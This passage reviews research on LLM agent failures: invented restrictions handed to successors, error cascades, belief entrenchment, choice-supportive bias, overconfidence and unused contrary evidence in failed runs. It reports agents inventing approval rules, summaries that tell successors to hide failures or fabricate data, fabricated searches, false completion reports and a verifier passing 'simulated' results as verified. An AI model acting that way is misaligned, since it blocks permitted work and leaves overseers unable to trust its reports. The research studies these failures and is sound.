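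A change to the system prompt prevented most of the invented restrictions. The original prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of held-out summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for approvals that the agent needed barely changed. The new sentence was accurate for these tasks because their rules named every required approval. In a workplace with unwritten rules, it might stop an agent from asking for approval when it should.

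Chu also cites reports by OpenAI of similar behaviour during the training of its models. In one, a successor obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented. In another, OpenAI flagged 2.15% of summaries for one model and 0.27% for a second because they contained instructions for the successor to hide failures or make up missing data.

### Errors passed between models

A model with knowledge of its own might correct an error it receives. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of two or three models on questions about ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all the earlier answers. An automatic score rated each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that were less well supported. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

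Results for individual claims show the same pattern. When one model passed claims to the next, the later model corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and made 7.3% worse. The share of hallucinated claims that survived unchanged fell from 24.7% at the first handover to 17.9% at the second. But later models also deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2% of claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the chain.

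However, the fall in the score may have little to do with passing answers along, because the published averages imply that the models always worked in the same order. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.417564, exactly the mean of the first-position scores in the two kinds of chain. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.272413, exactly the last-position score in chains of three. Llama might have scored just as low if it had answered first. Jamshidi and colleagues would have needed to vary the order to separate the effect of position from the effect of the model.

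The setting also makes correction easier, because a model that reads a false claim about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training. The successors in Chu's study had no way to check a false approval, since the history that contradicted it was gone.

### Belief entrenchment

An agent can also hold on to an opinion that no experimenter planted. Belief entrenchment is the tendency to update towards what one already believed, whatever the evidence. It is hard to recognise in a single case, because an agent that grows more confident may have found good reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for it statistically across many questions.

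Their test relies on a property of rational belief. A forecaster who says 70% today, and expects on average to say 80% after further thought, should say 80% already. The current belief should therefore give no clue to the direction of the next change. If $b$ is the belief before a stretch of reasoning and $\Delta b$ is the change that follows, then

$$E[\Delta b \mid b = p] = 0 \quad \text{for every } p$$

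Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. To measure departures from it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = M\,b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the variation that the line doesn't explain. The table gives an invented example with two reasoners who each consider four questions.

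| Starting belief | Change in reasoner A's belief | Change in reasoner B's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3 points | +5 points |
| 40% | −1 point | −5 points |
| 60% | +1 point | −5 points |
| 80% | +3 points | +5 points |

The score measures how predictable a reasoner's changes in belief are, not how large they are. Reasoner A's changes rise by two points for every 20 points of starting belief, so its score is 2/20, or 0.1. It becomes surer of whatever it already leaned towards. Reasoner B changes its mind by more on every question, but a line through its changes, plotted against starting belief, is flat, so its score is zero.

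He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and had GPT-4o rate the belief expressed at each step of their reasoning. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject gave a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for decisions on accepting conference papers, and 0.103 for contested opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. Each score covers one step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate over several. If a score of 0.1 applied at every step, with beliefs moving away from 50%, a belief of 60% would reach about 66% after five steps with no new evidence.

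Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.082 with an instruction to favour the initial belief, and the margins of error overlap. The prompts mattered more for forecasts, where the averages across the six models were 0.018, 0.031 and 0.062, in the same order. When two copies of a model debated, none of the 18 scores for forecasts differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 for conference papers were significantly positive.

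A positive Martingale Score doesn't prove that the reasoning is bad. A model's first estimates may be too cautious. If events that it first rates at 80% happen 90% of the time, moving up from 80% is predictable but also right. Some evidence from forecasts counts against this explanation. Models and prompts with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to produce forecasts with worse Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Forecasts by models reasoning alone did slightly better than that where the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse where it was about 0.04. He and colleagues found no such link for conference papers, and contested opinions have no correct answer to check against.

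The experiment also covers only how beliefs change while a model reasons without new evidence from searches or tools. An agent that ignores an error message may show the same tendency, but the score wouldn't measure it.

### Choice-supportive bias

People often think better of an option after choosing it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for this bias in 19 models in use in 2024. One agent chose between two candidates, each described by three good, three bad and three neutral traits, assigned at random. Another agent learned of the decision and explained what the neutral traits suggested about each candidate. GPT-4o then rated the explanations from −5 (hostile) to +5 (favourable).

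An even-handed evaluator should rate the neutral traits of both candidates alike. Most of the models rated the chosen candidate's traits as neutral or favourable, and all of them rated the rejected candidate's as unfavourable. In the same task, 284 people, nearly all with a university education, gave average ratings of +2.11 for the candidate they had chosen and −2.17 for the other. Many of the models were less biased than these participants.

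Part of this gap could be reasonable, because the decision itself is weak evidence that the chosen candidate was better. Zhuang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing "was chosen" in the evaluator's prompt to "was chosen by you". The average rating of the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and that of the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 points to 5.8. The increase is uncertain, since the 2.30 average had a standard error of 2.09. If the increase is real, telling a model that it made the decision is enough to strengthen the bias. This would resemble self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action more favourably when it appears as the model's own.

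The bias also affected recall. In a separate test, 17 models chose between pairs of options and then matched each feature to the option it belonged to. Most models were more likely to attribute good features to the option they had chosen, even though the descriptions were still in their context. Larger models usually did this less than smaller ones from the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. An agent with this bias could misreport the case for its own plan even when the facts are in its context.

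### Escalation of commitment

A biased description matters more if it leads an agent to keep putting resources into a bad plan. Doing this because of what one has already put in is called escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (*Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for it with a classic experiment from organisational psychology. In the original, people were most likely to keep funding a failing business division when they had chosen it themselves.

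On its own, o4-mini did the opposite. Playing a financial executive, it gave \$10 million to one of two divisions, learned how that division had performed over five years, and then divided another \$20 million between them. If its own choice had done badly, it gave that division an average of \$4.65 million, slightly less than the \$5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the failed choice. A successful division received more than \$14 million, whoever had chosen it. In 500 trials as an adviser, o4-mini never backed an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division.

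The model behaved differently when two copies of it decided together, exchanging three rounds of messages about how to divide the money after a failed investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were peers. If this result is right, adding a second agent can strengthen commitment to a failing plan, which is a problem for any system that relies on agents to check each other.

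These two escalation rates may be unreliable because the published results are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report the same numbers, 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, for the average share of the money that went to one of the divisions, consumer products. The groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average share should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the error may extend to how the researchers classified escalation.

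In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-declining division for more than twenty years. The executive's stock options were tied to the division, their job and reputation were at risk, and they were going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. The model put an average of 68.95% of a \$50 million budget into the division, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

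Barkett and colleagues compared this result with an even split, but they didn't run the same story without the personal pressures. So it isn't clear which detail mattered, or whether the financial facts alone would have produced an even split. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, so the model may have played the part accurately instead of misjudging the investment.

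o4-mini may have abandoned its failed choice, while other models defended theirs, because its evidence left less room for interpretation. As the lone investor, it had years of financial results to consult, whereas a neutral trait or a contested opinion is open to almost any interpretation. This explanation would also fit the finding that Martingale Scores were lower for forecasts than for opinions. But the studies used different models and measured different things. Testing the explanation would require giving one model the same choice while varying how clear the evidence is.

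### What artificial tasks can show about real work

These experiments are best at establishing causes. Serval's count went wrong because of one altered number, and some of Chu's successors acted without permission because of one sentence. The experiments don't measure how often the same thing happens in real work, because the experimenter decides how often the error occurs.

To get a rough answer, Sinha and colleagues searched annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress on the basis of their own output. By their estimate, something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The pattern seems common, but without a planted error the records can't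 show that the first mistake caused the later ones. For example, an agent that misunderstands a shop's search box would keep misusing it even if its history contained no mistakes.

In real tasks, feedback from tools can serve the same purpose as Serval's reminder if the agent acts on it, which the agent waiting for Alex Turner did not do. Errors planted in tasks without feedback may therefore last longer than they would in ordinary work.

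The experiments on summaries may be more relevant to current agents than those on running totals. Self-conditioning disappeared in the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, and most agents now reason before they act. Chu's models also reasoned, but the unsupported rules often began in their reasoning. Model size made little difference. On the same held-out tasks, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.3% of summaries by gpt-oss-120b and 1.7% of those by Qwen3-235B, close to the rates for the much smaller models.

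## Whether agents can tell how likely they are to succeed

An agent that could tell which of its runs were likely to fail could use that to decide when to check its work or ask for help. In most tests of this ability, agents greatly overestimate how often they succeed. Whether they still report higher confidence on runs that succeed than on runs that fail depends on the kind of task and on when they are asked.

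### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success at several points in the same coding tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software projects. The average task involves 107 lines of code in about four files, and a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests.

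A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but couldn't run it. Before the work, it saw only the task and the repository. During the work, it saw the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In one version of this last review, it had instructions to look for bugs before estimating. The table shows the average estimates.

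| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Only one of the 18 averages is below the actual success rate. If a developer accepted every patch that the reviewing agent rated at 70% or higher, 72% of the failed patches would get through with the standard review. Across all the methods, the agents rated 62% of failures at 70% or higher, but only 11% of successes below 30%.

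The next table shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

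Confidence fell during the task in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". This drop was a poor warning of failure, because average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so stopping its runs when confidence dropped would have ended good runs as well as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose to 0.64 by the halfway point.

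Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17% three-quarters of the way through a run but 61% for the finished patch. The mid-run agent read a record that included any false starts, while the final reviewer saw only the patch, which may look tidy however the agent arrived at it.

For all three models, estimates made before the work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than the standard review was. This is surprising, because the reviewer had everything the first agent had plus the patch, but the evidence is weak. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. If there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimate one time in eight, and these three weren't independent because they used the same tasks.

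Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a Chromium option that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw a patch whose logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

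### Asking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt was meant to counter this effect by making the reviewer look for reasons to reject the patch. In one task, a patch added an identifier to the list of fields that Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetches by default. The standard reviewer gave this one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer correctly spotted that a later function would still leave the field out of the output, and gave the change a 25% chance.

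Kaddour and colleagues compared the two prompts overall using the expected calibration error. This measure groups estimates by confidence level, then averages the gaps between mean confidence and actual success rate, weighting each group by its size. The bug-finding prompt reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failures that had been given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

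The bug-finding reviewer gave better estimates but cost more than twice as much as the standard reviewer, \$0.52 per task instead of \$0.23. It also took an average of 23.4 steps, compared with 12.7, so some of the improvement may come from examining the code for longer rather than from the wording of the prompt.

Because most patches failed, lowering every estimate would have improved calibration by itself. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which would mean that it also helped the reviewer recognise failures.

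For GPT, the drop was 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for those that failed, so the prompt lowered its confidence by about the same amount in both cases. The drop was 8 points for passing patches and 16 for failing ones with Claude, and 5 and 18 with Gemini. Those two models seem to have become somewhat better at telling the two kinds of patch apart, but neither difference was statistically significant.

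Platt scaling would have been an easier way to improve GPT's calibration. It uses runs with known outcomes to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success. On the standard reviews, it reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But it doesn't change how well the confidence scores separate successes from failures, so the AUROC would still be 0.58.

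Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether their predictions were correct. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Rating a patch in the conversation that produced it

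Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers always saw the patch in a fresh context. In practice, users often ask a coding agent to check its work in the same conversation, where the patch appears as the agent's own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this changes how the agent rates the patch. They asked models to fix problems from SWE-bench and rate the correctness of their patches on a ten-point scale, then ran the tests to see which patches worked.

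The model rated the same patch under three conditions. In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other two, the model had written the patch itself and rated it either in the same response or in its next one. GPT-5's ratings separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in the baseline, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated the patch in the same response and to 0.92 when it did so in the next.

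The ratings rose mainly for patches that failed, so they distinguished failed patches from successful ones less well. The bias depended on the model having written the code itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a conversation that presented them as Claude's own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a reviewer only on another model's code could therefore miss the bias.

Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias, although they tested ratings of how harmful the code was, not how correct it was. Moving the patch to a new conversation is a simpler remedy. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference to its rating.

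Self-attribution bias cannot explain the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, because their reviewers saw the patches in a new context. They also used 25 patches to test whether models favored their own work. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT succeeded more often in the main experiment, so quality may explain much of the difference. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

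The AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation is also far above the 0.51 to 0.58 in Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviews. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in a single attempt, and the failed patches must have been easy to recognise for the ratings to separate them so well from the successful ones. An agent that works for many steps may fix its obvious mistakes and leave only the subtle ones. Khullar and colleagues didn't test such long runs, so the size of the bias in them is unknown.

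### What newer models do

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, repeated the basic test in November with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model reviewed finished code in a fresh environment, with no sign of who had written it. The models could write and run their own tests, unlike Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, and they gave a verdict rather than a probability.

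The models were right about whether code was correct 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of the wrong code and rejected 8% of the correct code. The AUROC of these accept-or-reject verdicts is the average of the share of wrong code rejected and the share of correct code accepted. It is about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra.

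This evaluation was harder than most because Cuadron and Gupta paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Knowing which requests were difficult therefore couldn't help a reviewer, who had to find the fault in the code. Reviewers also saw only a written specification, while hidden tests determined which code was correct, so some of their mistakes may reflect an unclear specification.

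The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code, even though they reviewed it in a new conversation and nothing identified it as theirs. Each accepted between 68% and 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected less of their own correct code. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a request when writing the code misreads it the same way when reviewing it.

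Newer models are also overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal, given only the task description. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

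*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can manage their running time, included a small test of self-assessment. Agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy, then estimate their score on hidden tests from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, and their estimates had little correlation with their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes giving an estimate in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50.

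Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This may reflect the tasks more than the model's caution, because Opus 5 averaged 96.8 on its first attempt, which left almost no room to overrate itself. On a task to rebuild the PHP programming language, however, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70 but scored 7 and 14.5.

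Misplaced confidence in an intermediate result can also misdirect the rest of a run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that run experiments and decide after each one whether it improved the result. In one task, a speedrun, the agents reported improvements several times more often than they achieved them. Results differed more between two runs of the same configuration than they did after most of the agents' changes, so the agents often mistook chance for progress. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

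### Predicting failure from the whole run

A developer can look for signs of trouble in the run itself instead of asking the agent how it did. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposes a method for this, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each token, or piece of text, as it writes. A low probability means the model could easily have written something else.

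The method summarises these probabilities in 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, others how much it varies within a step. A third group covers the first and last steps, and a fourth the length and structure of the run. A simple statistical model then combines the numbers $x_1$ to $x_{48}$ into an estimated probability of success $C$:

$$C = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)$$

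The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from past runs with known outcomes. One version sets many weights to zero and keeps only the most useful features. The table compares that version with the agent's own stated confidence on three benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has questions written to challenge experts.

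| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the error almost disappeared, but this improvement was the least useful for finding failures. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate successful runs from failed ones, barely changed. The method had mainly learned that the agent rarely succeeds on this benchmark. On SimpleQA and GPQA, it also got noticeably better at telling successful and failed runs apart.

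Training the method on one kind of task doesn't always carry over to another. A version trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had a calibration error of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a version trained on the exam itself. Both had an AUROC of 0.645, so they ranked the runs equally well, but the MMLU-Pro version's estimates were far too high for such a hard test.

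Zhang and colleagues also trained one version on seven benchmarks together and tested it on GAIA, which it hadn't seen. Its calibration error was better than that of a version trained on GAIA (0.118 compared with 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 compared with 0.686).

The method needs token probabilities, which some developers don't make available, and past runs with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested it mostly on question answering, with older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and used another language model to judge which answers were correct. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) have since tested it on interactive coding tasks in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, using three small open models that could take up to ten turns. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 across nine combinations of model and task, and it beat a simpler score based on average token probability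 in all nine. For one model's Python tasks, the simpler score had a calibration error of only 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

Mammen and colleagues got better results from the models' internal activations. One method averages the activations at the points where the agent chooses an action, and trains a simple classifier to predict success from them. The other tracks how the activations change during the run. In all nine combinations, one of these two methods had the highest AUROC, between 0.704 and 0.842. A small model's activations therefore contain information about its chances of success that its token probabilities don't capture. The model may not be able to report this information when asked, since it was a classifier that extracted it.

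### How early a warning can come

All of these methods would be more useful if they worked before the agent finished. Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether they do in *Last Step Matters* (2026), using research questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. Five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also calculated several measures from token probabilities.

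At the last step, agents' stated confidence predicted well whether the run would succeed, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Statistical models that combined the measures did no better than stated confidence alone. In another experiment, restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through.

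Li and colleagues attribute the weak link between early confidence and success to agents changing direction. A search that looks hopeless at step 10 may succeed because the agent tries something else at step 12. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 such switches. Confidence was almost uncorrelated with the outcome before the last switch, but moderately correlated five steps after it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the same pattern might appear without any switching.

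The mid-run results match those of Kaddour and colleagues, but the final ones don't. On Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, confidence stated at the end predicted success barely better than chance. Newer models may partly explain the difference, since Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 for stated confidence on text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Zhang and colleagues' older models had reached 0.61. But the still newer models in Cuadron and Gupta's test performed close to chance, so the task must matter too. An agent that has found a person's biography can check it against each clue in the question, whereas a reviewer of a patch has to imagine what hidden tests might catch.

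The studies also tested different abilities. Li and colleagues compared runs on different questions, so an agent could score well partly by recognising which questions were hard. Cuadron and Gupta's paired design removed that advantage.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured these two abilities separately while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state better confidence. At each step, the model gave a confidence $c$ that the whole task would succeed. Once the outcome $Y$ was known, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model earned the reward

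$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance. If the true chance is 30%, a model that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 90% earns 0.43.

Training on recorded runs raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld's household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on text-based games and from 0.46 to 0.85 on a simulated online shop. Much of this improvement may require little insight, because a predictor given only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. For example, an agent that is still searching for an object after 40 steps has probably failed. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors, the trained model's AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

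In a second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at the household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it succeeded as often as before. From its first step, it could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail, although there was some early sign of this ability in the text-based games.

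Recognising hard tasks is enough to decide which ones to give to a person or a stronger model before work begins. Deciding when to interrupt a run requires the agent to recognise that this particular attempt has gone wrong, and there is much weaker evidence that agents can do that. Hathidara's agents were small and worked in simple environments, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a leading model notice when its work on a long coding task has gone wrong.

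## Where errors enter failed runs and why they are not caught

Experiments with planted errors show that a mistake can persist, but the experimenter chooses the mistake and its timing. To learn where agents go wrong on their own, researchers read the records of failed runs. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose paper describes the Alex Turner run, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. The errors usually entered early. Most runs then produced evidence against the error, but the agents rarely acted on it.

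### What the 95-run study recorded

All but seven of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that require web research and other tools. Of these, 29 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. Another 59 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of named experts.

In each run, Wang and colleagues traced the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. They recorded the step where it entered, the kind of mistake it was, and the later steps that reused it. They also recorded whether anything in the run contradicted the error before the failure showed, whether an agent or tool flagged a problem, what response followed, and whether that response removed the error. Every entry that named a step had to point to it in the log so that a reader could check it.

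Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one in full. Wang and colleagues don't know how often people would have made the same judgements, but they could partly check Claude's against the Who&When runs, because human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in each of those. Claude chose the same step as the annotators in 45% of 88 runs and was within one step in 59%. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption and the agent was only acting on it at the step people had marked.

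### Early errors and late symptoms

In the Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, equivalent to step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Of all 95 errors, 42% were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search that never happened, or giving a mapping tool the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key. Misread or overlooked observations made up 11%. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team of experts a garbled or different task, so they never saw the real question.

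The figure of 0.18 partly reflects how long agents continue after an error. If an agent goes wrong at step 10 and stops at step 20, the mistake came halfway through the run, but if it continues to step 100, the same mistake came a tenth of the way through. Counting steps avoids this problem. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) counted steps in 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. The agents combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses, and worked on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of problems to solve through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

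Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. Lock-in, Zhao and colleagues' term for the point after which the agent never got back on track, came at a median of about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. Within each run, the median gap between the error and lock-in, when repair was still possible, was one step, shorter than the five steps between the two medians. In 39% of runs there was no gap.

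In one run, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2 it ran a command to enter the folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong place and learned that it was not in a project only at step 23, when it tried to save the work. Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6. The agent could presumably still have moved the files at step 23, so lock-in describes what this agent did and doesn't mean that repair was impossible.

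Unchecked assumptions like this one were the largest cause of decisive errors, at 31%. Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the errors to misuse of available information, including neglected requirements and misread output, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. Models that know more would therefore not necessarily avoid most of these failures.

The delay also appears with newer models. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop applications, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. The median error surfaced 17 steps after the mistake that caused it. In one case, Kimi-K3 had to repeat a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on anyway, and wrongly reported at step 43 that it had finished. The study's harness showed the agents only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the screenshot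 that might have revealed such a mistake was often gone by the time its effects appeared.

Some failures build up gradually and have no single origin. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found a gradual build-up with no turning point. A method that assigns one responsible step to every failed run will assign one to these runs too.

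Mistakes tended to follow other mistakes. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult stretch of a task, or a false belief that makes each later step wrong.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

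In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those runs, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

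Something flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). It was the agent that had erred or its orchestrator in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress ledger and often detected that the team was stuck in a loop. It then chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Across the sample, agents responded in some way in 34 runs. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

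That last result follows almost entirely from how Wang and colleagues chose which errors to trace. They traced only errors whose consequences reached the final failure, so an error that the agents had fully corrected was very unlikely to be included. The agents did fix other errors. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure later than the human annotators did, and in most of these the annotators had marked a real error that the agents later fixed. The 88% probably overstates the problem for a similar reason. When agents use contrary evidence to correct themselves, the run may succeed and so be left out of a collection of failed runs.

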